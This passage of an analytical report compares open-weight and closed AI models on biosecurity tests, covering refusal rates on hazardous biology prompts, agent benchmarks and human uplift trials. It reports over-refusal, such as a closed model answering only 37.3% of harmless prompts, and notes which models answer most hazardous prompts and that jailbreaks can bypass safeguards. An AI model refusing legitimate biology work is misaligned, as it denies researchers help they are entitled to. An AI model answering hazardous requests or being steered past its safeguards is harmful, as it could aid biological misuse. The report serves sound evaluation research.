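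Marshall and colleagues ran 52 models on BioTIER between April and July 2026. Refusal rates on the hazardous prompts ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model, to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Among open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b refused the most, at 47.1%, and GLM-5.2 refused 33.4%. Some closed models also had low refusal rates, such as Google's Gemini 2.5 models, which refused only about one hazardous prompt in ten.

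Someone who wants answers to hazardous questions doesn't need to try many models. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398 hazardous prompts in at least four of ten attempts. The best combination of six models raised the total only to 388. These figures count answers of any quality, including wrong ones.

By November 2026, some open-weight models refused well over half of the hazardous prompts. In Reflection's tests, Muse Glimmer refused 77.1%, Beam 64.6% and gpt-oss-120b 61.3%. Muse Glimmer is a small model, with 30 billion parameters according to the *Muse Glimmer 30B* model card. The other ten models, including Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, refused at most 35.9%. Apart from Beam, the open-weight models with the highest biology scores still answered most of the hazardous prompts.

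The two results for gpt-oss-120b differ by 14 points although its weights have not changed, so the difference must come from how the two groups ran the model or judged its responses. The groups used different AI judges, for instance, and one of Reflection's three judges was gpt-oss-120b itself. Refusal rates from different testers are therefore no easier to compare than knowledge scores.

The safeguards on closed models can change. Marshall and colleagues retested four of these models in July, only weeks after the first run. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on hazardous prompts had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%, while GPT-5.5's had fallen from 67.2% to 52.3%. Almost all of Gemini's refusals in July came from a filter outside the model, whereas none had in the first run.

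Closed models can also refuse harmless prompts. According to SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 answered only 37.3% of the harmless prompts on 29 October. A week later, apparently after Anthropic changed its filters, it answered 56.7% and still refused about 99% of the hazardous ones. All 13 open-weight models in Reflection's comparison answered at least 97% of the harmless prompts. A weaker open-weight model could easily have been more useful than Opus 5.5 that week to a biologist with a legitimate question near a sensitive subject.

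*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) found similar differences in protein design. It gave 19 models the same 141 research requests, which ranged from work on harmless human proteins to work on proteins from dangerous organisms. Outright refusal rates ran from 0.1% to 94.6%. Almost all refusals from Anthropic's models carried the same reason code, so Weidener and colleagues attributed them more to the service through which people reach the models than to the weights. When they varied the general instructions that precede a request, refusal rates changed by at most 6.7 percentage points for Anthropic's models and by 27 to 87 points for the three other models they checked.

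CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answers sensitive biology questions more often than American models do, which is consistent with BioTIER's results. CAISI used AI judges to decide whether a response fully complied. It measured detail by the share of relevant keywords in the response, so a wrong answer could also score as detailed. Publicly known jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed. Because CAISI left the model's trained-in refusals in place, it regards its results as a minimum estimate of how easily people could misuse the model.

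### Knowledge and available answers

The number of correct answers a user receives depends on a model's knowledge and how often it answers. Suppose a closed model could answer 70 of 100 sensitive questions correctly and an open-weight model could answer 50, a knowledge gap of 20 points. If the open-weight model refuses 35% of the questions, and neither model's refusals depend on whether it could answer correctly, the open-weight model's user gets about 33 correct answers.

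If the closed model refuses half of the questions, roughly the share of BioTIER's hazardous prompts that GPT-5.5 refused in July, its user gets 35 correct answers and the gap almost disappears. If it refuses 95%, as Anthropic's most cautious models did, its user gets three or four correct answers, far fewer than the open-weight model gives, even though the open-weight model knows less.

These numbers are only an illustration, because neither BioTIER nor CAISI's test checks whether the answers are right. Marshall and colleagues plan to add a measure of answer quality to BioTIER. But Anthropic's models refuse so much more often than most open-weight models that the open-weight models would have to be wrong nearly all the time for the ranking to change. Closed models that refuse less could rank above or below the open-weight models.

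The calculation also assumes that people accept a refusal. For someone who could bypass every safeguard on both models, the gap would again be 70 correct answers to 50, though bypassing the safeguards is much harder with the closed model.

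## Multi-step biology tasks carried out by AI agents

Most of the tests described so far measure how well a model answers individual questions. An AI agent is a language model connected to software, called a harness, that passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the output. This lets the model search databases, write and run code, and use the results to decide what to do next, sometimes for hours.

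In an agent test, an AI agent works toward a goal, such as finding which genes differ between two groups of samples, and is scored on the files or figures it submits. An agent that has the biological knowledge it needs can still fail by opening the wrong file, misreading an error message or stopping one step early.

### How errors accumulate

In a hypothetical task with ten independent steps, all of which must succeed, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish the task about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish about 35% of the time (0.90¹⁰). A gap of 5 percentage points per step becomes a gap of 25 points on the task, so a wider gap on agent tests does not by itself show that open-weight models are further behind on the individual steps. All-or-nothing marking has the same effect on VCT scores.

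Agents can notice and fix their mistakes, so two models that know the same amount of biology can complete tasks at different rates. If both make an error on 10% of steps, but one corrects half of its errors, that model will finish a ten-step task about 60% of the time and the other about 35%, assuming any uncorrected error causes the task to fail.

Some evidence suggests that real errors build up in this way. *OmicsBench* (Shaked and Nagisetty, 2026) split 97 data-analysis projects into 662 linked requests and gave them to agents one at a time. Every agent's average score fell by 6 to 12 points between the first request and the second. Every agent also did worse on requests that built on its own earlier answers.

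*BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) shows a less regular pattern among agents asked to repeat the analyses of 20 published studies from the raw data. Agents reproduced 30% of the results that came directly from the raw data, 44% of those one step further on, and 24% of those further still. If errors simply compounded with each step, agents should have done best on the first group. The size of the raw files may explain why they didn't, since the files averaged 67 gigabytes per study and agents did far worse on the largest ones.

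### Reproducing published findings

In October 2026, *BioStudyBench* (Li, Karim and Gensbigler, 2026) tested whether agents could use public data to match the findings of 25 biomedical studies. The studies first appeared between July and September 2026, after each model's reported training cutoff, so the training data is unlikely to include their results.

The agent receives a neutral question and the name of a public data source, such as a national health survey. It must download the records, work out what the variables mean, choose a statistical method and report a result. It passes if its main figure falls within the original study's 95% confidence interval. If the study reported only an association, the agent must match its direction and statistical significance.

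Each model attempted every task three times with data and tools, and three times without them, when it had to predict the result from what it already knew.

| Model | Type | Passed without data | Passed with data and tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 50.7% | 94.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Closed | 40.0% | 94.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 46.7% | 93.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Closed | 24.0% | 74.7% |
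| GLM 5.3 | Open-weight | 26.7% | 81.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open-weight | 25.3% | 76.0% |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | Open-weight | 26.7% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Open-weight | 24.0% | 56.0% |

Open-weight models averaged 26% without data and 70% with it, while closed models averaged 40% and 89%. With data, the gap stays at about 20 points even when the weakest model of each type is left out.

It is hard to say whether data and tools widened the gap. The gap between the averages grew from just under 15 points to just over 19, but the gap between the best models shrank from 24 points to 13. GPT-6 Astra was close to the maximum score and had little room left to pull ahead. Measured by relative failure rates, however, the gap between the best models grew. GLM 5.3 failed about 1.5 times as often as GPT-6 Astra without data, and 3.5 times as often with it.

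The sample is also small, so the 13-point gap between GLM 5.3 and GPT-6 Astra comes to about three tasks out of 25. Repeating each task three times measures how much a model varies between runs, but not how it would do on other studies. With a different 25 studies, GLM 5.3 could easily have scored five to eight points higher or lower.

The 25 studies also aren't typical of biology. Li, Karim and Gensbigler started from 404,019 publication records and kept only studies with accessible public data and a single finding that a program could grade. They also excluded findings that GPT-6 Sol could guess from the question. The examples they describe concern hospital costs, deaths after medical procedures, and magnesium levels and depression. This is ordinary health research, with no laboratory work and nothing close to misuse. Kimi K3, one of the strongest open-weight models, wasn't in the comparison.

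### Routine data analysis

*BioAgent Bench* (Fa, Čuljak and colleagues, January 2026) also covers ordinary research. It gave agents ten common bioinformatics tasks, such as finding the mutation behind an inherited disease in a family's DNA. The score is the share of necessary steps that an agent completed, as judged by GPT-5.1. The scoring prioritized completion over accuracy, so an agent could score 100% and still have some results wrong.

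Claude Opus 4.5 scored 100%. The best open-weight model, GLM-4.7, scored 82.5%, and the other four scored between 63% and 81%, each in the harness where it did best. Fa and colleagues read some of the runs and found that some open-weight models were more likely to get stuck trying to fix the same error or to stop early. They also describe the open-weight models as more variable, but the evidence for this is thinner because they measured consistency over repeated runs only for GPT-5.2. The open-weight models finished too few tasks for this to be measured.

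The gap seems to depend heavily on how much instruction the agent gets. *NIBench* (Zhong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 56 brain-imaging tasks, once with a written procedure and once with only the goal. The best closed model led the best open-weight one by 15 points with the procedure and by 29 points without it. Without the procedure, the three best open-weight models lost 61 points on tasks with several processing steps, compared with 14 points on tasks that needed a single tool. All eight open-weight models ran on local machines, and the comparison left out the largest open-weight models, so these figures probably overstate the gap between the best open-weight and closed models.

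BixBench3 included larger open-weight models and specified which methods every agent should use. The top four models were nearly tied, with GPT-5.6 Sol at 48%, Kimi K3 at 47%, and GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 both at 46%. With 20 tasks, these differences are too small to rank the four reliably. Claude Opus 5 scored only 41%, partly because it put some of its results in the wrong format.

OmicsBench doesn't show a clear divide either. The 12 models it tested scored between 43% and 57% without feedback, and closed models came both first (Claude Opus 5) and last (Grok 4.3). *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) also found open-weight models competitive with closed ones on a different kind of task, drawing conclusions from published health research, though some models may have seen the answers in training.

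### Tests built for biosecurity

UK AISI and SecureBio built ReproBAIT to test whether agents can recreate specialised biological AI tools from published descriptions. If they can, keeping a tool's code private gives its developer less control over who can use it. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) compared two open-weight models with two closed ones on three tools and scored each copy as a percentage of the original's performance on one measure.

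All four models matched the simplest tool and none clearly succeeded with the most complex, so only the middle tool separated them. With the full research paper to work from, the closed models Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 110% and 91% on that tool, while the open-weight models Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-2.4T averaged 92% and 77%. The best open-weight model was therefore well behind Claude Opus 5 but level with GPT-5.6 Sol. Each average covers only three attempts, and Kimi K3's ranged from 81% to 98%.

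SecureBio's *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can carry out three practical tasks that combine molecular biology with programming. The paper tested six closed models and two open-weight ones, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5. On the two more routine tasks, Kimi K2.5 averaged 74% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 97%. Both open-weight models beat the human experts' average on all three tasks, though the experts lost marks for programming errors as well as biology mistakes.

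The third task is more sensitive, and four of the six closed models always or nearly always refused it. Of the two that answered, one scored higher than both open-weight models and the other scored lower than both. Two closed models are too few to estimate a gap. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* warns that even the whole benchmark covers only a small part of the abilities someone would need to cause harm.

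### Whether the gap is wider than on questions

This table gives the best score of each type on the tests that allow a direct comparison:

| Agent test | Best open-weight score (%) | Best closed score (%) | Score gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BixBench3 | 47 (Kimi K3) | 48 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 1 |
| BioStudyBench, with data | 81 (GLM 5.3) | 95 (GPT-6 Astra) | 13 |
| NIBench, procedure supplied | 85 (Qwen3.5 122B) | 99 (Claude Opus 5.5) | 15 |
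| BioAgent Bench | 83 (GLM-4.7) | 100 (Claude Opus 4.5) | 18 |
| ReproBAIT, middle tool, full paper | 92 (Kimi K3) | 110 (Claude Opus 5) | 18 |
| ABC-Bench, two routine tasks | 74 (Kimi K2.5) | 97 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 23 |
| NIBench, procedure withheld | 66 (Qwen3.5 27B) | 95 (Claude Opus 5.5) | 29 |

Most of these gaps are wider than the one to five points that separate the best models on SecureBio's tests of virology, human pathogens and molecular biology. They are similar to the 20-point gap on World Class Bio.

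These results may overstate the current gap. BioAgent Bench and ABC-Bench used older models, NIBench used smaller open-weight models, and long tasks magnify small differences. On BixBench3, Kimi K3 was much closer to the leaders than most open-weight models were on the other tests. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed by 5.5 points on BioMysteryBench, another agent test.

The gap in points is probably somewhat wider on agent tests than on question tests, especially when the agent has to choose its own method. None of these studies checked this directly by giving the same current models both kinds of test on the same biology. UK AISI found something similar in cybersecurity, where GLM-5.2 was further behind on a long simulated attack than on short tasks. None of the biology studies gives a lag in months, so it is unclear whether open-weight models also take longer to catch up on agent tasks.

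### Knowledge or skill with tools

Fa and colleagues think open-weight models struggle mainly because they are worse at working through long tasks, and less because they lack biological knowledge. To test this, they asked the models to write plans without carrying them out. Models with better plans tended to complete more of the work (a correlation of 0.61), and open-weight models tended to write worse plans. But Gemini 3 Pro wrote fairly weak plans and still completed nearly everything. The evidence is suggestive at best, because it covers only about a dozen models and relies on GPT-5.1 to grade the plans.

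In a more convincing experiment, they added about a thousand words of relevant but unnecessary background to each task and gave the tasks to GPT-5.2. On three of the ten tasks, it went from completing the work to completing none of it. It kept restating the task and then stopped, much as the weaker open-weight models had done. The extra text obviously hadn't removed any of GPT-5.2's knowledge of biology, so a model can fail in this way without lacking knowledge.

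Changing the harness can have an equally large effect. In BioAgent Bench, Qwen3-Coder completed none of the steps in OpenAI's Codex harness and 63% in OpenCode. In a smaller ReproBAIT experiment, Kimi K3 scored 72% in a simple harness and zero in Anthropic's Claude Code, probably because its commands to the tools failed. The two closed models' scores changed by less than two points, but each model used a harness from its own developer. Closed models can also do worse in an unfamiliar harness. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 97% in Codex to 68% in OpenCode.

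Some of GLM 5.3's failures on BioStudyBench also seem to come from poor reporting. In one task it correctly concluded that magnesium levels had no significant association with depression, then entered "negative" in the answer form. In another it calculated a figure close to the published one but submitted a different figure as its main answer.

Knowledge still affects how well agents carry out these tasks. In NIBench, the agents had the same tools and data whether or not they had the written procedure, but without it they had to know which processing steps brain images need and in what order. The open-weight models lost 38 points on average without the procedure and the closed models only 9, a difference that is hard to explain by poorer tool use alone. The near tie on BixBench3, where the agents had instructions, and the large gap on World Class Bio are also consistent with a gap in knowledge.

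Both causes therefore seem to contribute, and the balance probably depends on the model. Better training in general programming or a more suitable harness would improve a model's skill with tools without teaching it any biology, so removing biology from the training data would do little to prevent this. A person working with the agent could also supply a missing method or spot a failed step, but only studies with human participants can measure how often that happens.

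## Trials of whether AI helps people do biology

Two early studies, both from 2024, tested whether chatbots helped people plan a biological attack on paper. In RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, 36 people ranging from novices to experts drew up plans for a hypothetical attack. Plans made with one chatbot scored slightly higher than plans made with only the internet, and plans made with another scored slightly lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. OpenAI ran a similar exercise with 50 biology PhDs and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the average accuracy of their answers by 0.88 points out of 10 for the PhDs and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. RAND's participants used public versions of the models, which sometimes refused requests, whereas OpenAI supplied a research version with fewer safeguards.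 Because the models are long out of date and neither study involved laboratory work, both are now mainly of historical interest.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that Active Site, a research non-profit, ran in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The trial ran for eight weeks, with 39 four-hour sessions.

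Participants worked alone on five tasks. Three "core" tasks stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, joining pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), and producing a harmless virus. The other two were measuring small volumes of liquid, as a warm-up, and measuring RNA. Participants received a goal for each task but no method, and they had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

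The AI group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, with the safety filters switched off. GPT-5 became available six weeks into the trial. Both groups had four hours of training in using language models before the trial began.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did (5.2%), and five in the internet group (6.6%). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task:

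| Task | With AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The difference in growing cells came closest, with a p-value of 0.059. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit. A two-sided test would have roughly doubled the p-value.

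Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference in growing cells became statistically significant, at 80% against 63%. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the analysis did not adjust for the number of tasks compared, and excluding people who dropped out can upset the balance created by random assignment.

Other results also suggested that AI helped a little. The AI group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner and with fewer attempts. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed every step except the last one in the cloning task.

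After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers combined the results from all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this sort, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could therefore range from a small hindrance to a more than twofold improvement, though the estimated probability of some benefit was about 86%.

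The trial was too small to give a more precise estimate. Hong and colleagues had planned for 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. At the low success rates observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead of the internet group. The result is good evidence against a very large effect but provides little evidence for or against a moderate one.

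### Wrong advice in the cloning task

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that the models often gave participants wrong advice. For the paper, researchers at SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models to test whether hands-on skill was the main obstacle, as some people had inferred from the low success rates.

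They focused on a part of the cloning task that participants could do entirely on a computer, choosing the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set and a suitable method for joining them. According to the original records, 60 people in the AI group requested materials and 56 of them requested the right ones, but only 12 of those 56 made the correct products. It looked as though the other 44 had known what to do but failed in the lab.

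But a request counted as correct in the records if it included the right pieces, even when the person had also asked for several wrong ones. In the notebooks, 27 of the 60 people used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four used the right pieces with the wrong method. That leaves 29 people who could have succeeded, so the success rate at the bench was 12 out of 29 (41%) instead of 12 out of 56 (21%).

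If all 60 had started with a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 people would have finished the task. That is 32% of the whole AI group, compared with its actual 16% and the internet group's 18%. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. But bad planning could still have hidden a sizeable benefit.

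The models may not have caused all 27 wrong choices. A model can pick the right pieces only if the user supplies the relevant sequences and explains the goal, and some participants may have ignored good advice. The AI group's figures also can't show whether using AI led to more mistakes than searching the web would have.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the serious mistakes that the mid-2025 models made. The newer models also handle badly written prompts much better, which matters because novices write a lot of them. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that a future trial could find more uplift. That seems likely for cloning, where a wrong choice at the start made later work useless. The amount of extra uplift is hard to predict because it depends on whether people can recognise the newer models' better advice and carry it out.

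### Test questions and written protocols

AI had a much larger effect when novices worked on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, researchers from Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities gave novices eight sets of biology tasks, including the VCT, SecureBio's three newer question tests and LAB-Bench. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

Ten people without a science or engineering background answered the questions over two months, alternating between having AI and only the internet. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds and programming experience did the longer computing tasks, usually one each, with or without AI. Those with AI could choose among several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and use more than one at once.

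The study's main result is that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On the Human Pathogen test, the improvement was about fourfold. Novices with AI also outscored experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests with expert scores.

*Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, points out that accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, so people with AI still got most of the work wrong despite the multiplier of 4.16. Dividing 17 by 5 gives 3.4, so the multiplier probably comes from a statistical model rather than a simple comparison of averages. Scores are low partly because of all-or-nothing marking, and experts also score poorly on several of these tests.

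A more serious problem with using this result to judge whether benchmarks predict real help is that the participants were answering benchmark questions. Someone who knows no biology can paste a question into a model, copy the answer and score roughly what the model would have scored alone. A large improvement is therefore almost guaranteed once models are good at such tests, and is mostly evidence that the participants used the models.

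Surprisingly, models working alone often did better than novices using them, even though some of the participants had experience evaluating language models or writing prompts and were probably better than average users. Safeguards did not seem to be the main reason novices did worse, since 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they needed.

Some design choices could have made the measured effect smaller or larger. Participants knew whether they had AI, which may have affected their effort. For one long task, everyone received the key research paper, which probably reduced the advantage of AI. Because only ten people answered all the question tests, the results depend heavily on how those ten used the models.

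UK AISI asked people without scientific expertise to write an experimental protocol in virology. AISI reports that the odds of writing a feasible one were 4.7 times higher for people with AI than for people with the internet alone (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). It scores protocols out of 10, and any protocol that lacks an essential component gets less than 5 and counts as infeasible. AISI had some protocols tested in a laboratory to check these scores.

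This result is a ratio of odds, though people sometimes describe it as the AI group being "almost five times likelier" to succeed. If 5% of the internet group wrote a feasible protocol, 4.7 times the odds would mean that about 20% of the AI group did, or four times as many people. If 20% of the internet group did, it would mean about 54% of the AI group, or 2.7 times as many. AISI's trends report does not give the two success rates, so readers cannot tell how many more people succeeded with AI.

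### Comparing the effects on one scale

The studies report their results in different ways, so this table converts them all to odds ratios for comparison. An odds ratio of 1 means that AI made no difference. The figures for the laboratory trial are calculated from the numbers of people who succeeded, and their intervals are approximate because those numbers are small.

| What participants had to do | Odds ratio, AI against internet only | Confidence interval |
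|---|---|---|
| Write a feasible protocol (AISI) | 4.7 | 2.8 to 7.9 |
| Complete computer-based tasks (from 5% and 17%) | about 4 | |
| Grow cells in a laboratory | 1.8 | 0.9 to 3.5 |
| Complete the cloning task | 0.8 | 0.4 to 1.9 |
| Complete all three core laboratory tasks | 0.8 | 0.2 to 3.0 |

AI seems to have helped people much more with written work than with laboratory work. If it had raised the odds of completing the core laboratory tasks by a factor of 4.7, about 19 people in the AI group would have finished, instead of four. The difference is less certain for growing cells, because the top of the interval for that task overlaps with the bottom of AISI's interval.

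AISI has also run its own laboratory studies, which it describes more positively. It says that novices can succeed at difficult laboratory tasks with a language model's help, and that people who used the model more were more likely to succeed. But it has not published success rates or group sizes, and its summary does not compare the novices with people who had only the internet. In the Active Site trial, more than half of the internet group grew cells, so a novice's success with AI is weak evidence that AI was the reason.

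The link between use and success may exist because asking more questions helps, but people whose experiments are going well also have more reason to keep asking. Hong and colleagues did not find the same link among people growing cells. Heavy users of the models were not significantly more likely to succeed than light users.

### Why help on paper may not carry over to the laboratory

Wrong advice sets participants back much more in the laboratory than in a written task, which ends when they hand in an answer. In the laboratory they still have to carry out the answer, and an early mistake can waste all the work that follows. The transcripts contain plenty of wrong advice.

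An expert who receives a doubtful suggestion can check it against experience or ask a sharper question. Hong and colleagues think novices may lack the knowledge to do either. The VCT does not reveal this problem because experts write its scenarios.

Participants in the AI group sent the models an average of 23 prompts a day, but two in five never uploaded an image, although a photograph of unhealthy cells could have given a model more information than a beginner's description. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group came to think the models less helpful, while the internet group, which had no access to them, became more convinced that they would have helped.

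Tacit knowledge is the most familiar explanation, but the term covers several things. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) distinguish expert judgment that could be written down but usually isn't, muscle memory that is hard to put into words, and know-how that a group holds collectively. A language model may well supply some of the expert judgment, because it was trained on so much expert writing. It can describe a hand movement, but the user still has to practise it.

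Jia and colleagues argue that people overestimate this barrier by treating all laboratory skills as equally hard to learn. They think a novice can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision, or weeks without it, but that diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. They cite as evidence the thousands of students, some still at school, who learn basic laboratory methods every year. Most of those students have teachers, so they are an imperfect comparison for someone working alone.

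The Active Site trial is better evidence on this point because its participants had no teachers. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be hard for beginners, since it depends on clean technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Yet 55% of the internet group succeeded. More than 80% of both groups failed at cloning, which involves more planning and sequence analysis. Tacit knowledge cannot be the whole explanation if novices did best on a core task that was expected to depend on it.

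Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, so the internet group's success does not mean that practical skill was easy to acquire from text. Watching someone work may be a better way to learn such skills than reading instructions, and both groups could watch videos. This would reduce the benefit of having AI even if its advice were perfect.

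The novices also had some advantages: a stocked laboratory, almost eight weeks, and separate tasks that did not require them to run a whole project from start to finish. Someone without those advantages would face obstacles that the trial did not test. But a more determined or better-trained user might get more out of the models than the average participant did. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, says it is not yet clear whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effect. One of its researchers helped run the trial.

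Chance could explain some of the difference between the written and laboratory results, though probably not all of it. The laboratory trial produced only nine successes on its main measure, and the computer study relied on ten people for its question tests. Neither is precise enough to show how much smaller AI's benefit is in the laboratory than on written tasks.

### Benchmark scores and human results in 2025

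The laboratory trial is a useful check on benchmarks because its organisers chose the models partly for their scores on the VCT, ProtocolQA and CloningScenarios. On the VCT, o3 had scored about twice the experts' average and outscored 94% of the virologists on questions in their own specialities. If those scores measured practical help, one would expect the AI group to do much better than the internet group.

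In a separate survey, subject-matter experts and people with a record of accurate forecasting predicted that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, compared with 12% of the internet group. Both groups did worse than predicted, and the expected 15-point advantage did not appear. METR says that several people lowered their estimates of the current risk somewhat as a result.

The mismatch was clearest in cloning, where the AI group did no better than the internet group even though the models had done well on CloningScenarios. The problems in that test are already well defined, whereas participants had to work out what information the model needed, find it among their files, and notice if the reply was wrong.

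Better tests could reduce this mismatch. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 routine tasks in which an AI agent interprets raw experimental data. OpenAI says existing tests, which often use images selected for publication, may miss the failed experiments and conflicting observations of ordinary laboratory work. The data in the new test are closer to what a person at the bench would show a model. But the test measures the agent's work rather than the person's, so it does not replace a trial.

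The trial compared people who had several strong models with people who had none. It showed that, in mid-2025, access to models that scored well above the expert average on benchmarks did not produce a large improvement in what novices could complete in eight weeks. Because the trial did not compare people using stronger and weaker models, it cannot show whether models with higher scores give more practical help.

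The models used in the trial were also probably weaker in virology than some that anyone can now download. On the VCT's written questions, the best open-weight models of late 2026 score well above o3's 2025 score on the full test. If the improvement in advice that Rodriguez and colleagues found extends to open-weight models, novices using those models today might do better than the trial's AI group.

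### Open-weight and closed models in human trials

None of these trials compared open-weight with closed models, so the effect of the gap on people has not been measured. The Active Site trial blocked models from all developers except Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants in the computer-based study could combine models as they liked, so its results cannot be separated by type of model. AISI reports its protocol result for "frontier models" as a group.

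The closest thing to a direct comparison is an informal test in *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026). A researcher gave several models the same question about a method for preparing clinical samples, and a molecular biologist graded their reports. The open-weight Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each scored 85%, and Claude Opus 5 scored 75%. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer.

This test had one question and one grader, and nobody used the answers in a laboratory. Kimi K3 scored only 75% at a lower effort setting, so a 10-point difference could come from the settings as much as from the model.

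A proper comparison would randomly assign novices to an open-weight model, a closed model or the internet alone. METR says that adding another model to a trial is straightforward once participants have been recruited, because most of the costs are fixed. But the difference between two models is likely to be smaller than the difference between having AI and not having it, and detecting a smaller difference takes many more participants.

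Suppose that 55% of people with only the internet can grow cells successfully, that a closed model raises this to 69%, as in the Active Site trial, and that an open-weight model raises it half as much, to 62%. A trial would need about 700 people in each AI group to have an 80% chance of detecting the seven-point difference between the models. That is nine times as many as Active Site had in each group.

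Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. A trial could need fewer participants if it counted intermediate steps or gave each participant several short tasks. Trials with experienced biologists would test something different, because these biologists may be better at spotting bad advice and need less basic instruction. METR expects such trials to be harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success in original research is harder to define.

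## What a benchmark lag implies about misuse risk

A lag in test scores matters for misuse only if the scores have some bearing on what people can do with a model. The argument that they do has four premises:

1. The tests measure knowledge that is relevant to misuse.
2. Lack of that knowledge is what stops some people who would otherwise cause harm.
3. An open-weight model with a given score helps a person as much as a closed model with the same score.
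4. Nobody can rely on the safeguards of a downloaded model.

If all four are true, an ability that causes concern in a closed model today will be available without reliable safeguards once an open-weight model reaches the same score, perhaps three to eight months later. Critics have disputed each of the four.

### Whether the tests measure relevant knowledge

Ho and Berg object that even tests built around practical laboratory skill almost always miss many complications of real work. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) similarly argues that policy should rest on precise accounts of how AI could lead to physical harm and on realistic, controlled experiments.

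Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, announced a review of hundreds of papers on this problem. Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia with about 15 years in and around biodefence, asks what biosecurity tests of AI measure and how far those measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk. A test score describes a model, but risk also depends on who has the model, what they want and what other obstacles they face.

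The usual reply is that tests are the best evidence anyone can get cheaply. *Five Things (June 5, 2026)*, which Turner also wrote, summarises a version of this argument by Jasper Götting of SecureBio. Götting ranks the evidence in four tiers: reasoning from first principles, tests of models, trials with people, and an actual attack. He ranks trials above tests but argues that waiting for them is risky, because missing a real danger would do far more harm than a false alarm.

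Götting suggests using a trial's records to identify which benchmark tasks correlate with success in the laboratory, then running those tasks on every new model. Rodriguez and colleagues took a small step in this direction by checking whether newer models repeat the mistakes that misled Active Site's participants.

Ellison and colleagues also offer some support for the tests, since they found most of the recent gains on difficult tasks that are thought to matter for real-world risk. That link is still a theory, so it is reasonable to believe that the tests measure some relevant knowledge, but not to infer a particular rise in danger from a rise in score.

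### Whether missing knowledge is what stops people

Someone who wants to cause harm may lack materials or a laboratory, or may get caught. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) identifies three technical barriers for a lone attacker: finding a suitable pathogen, making it, and planning and carrying out an attack. Tests like the VCT mostly concern the laboratory work, so a high score doesn't show how much a model would help with the rest.

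The best-known objection is that making a pathogen takes tacit knowledge that no chatbot can pass on. Jia and colleagues reply that the real barrier is expert judgment, since basic laboratory skills are common: US institutions awarded roughly 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022.

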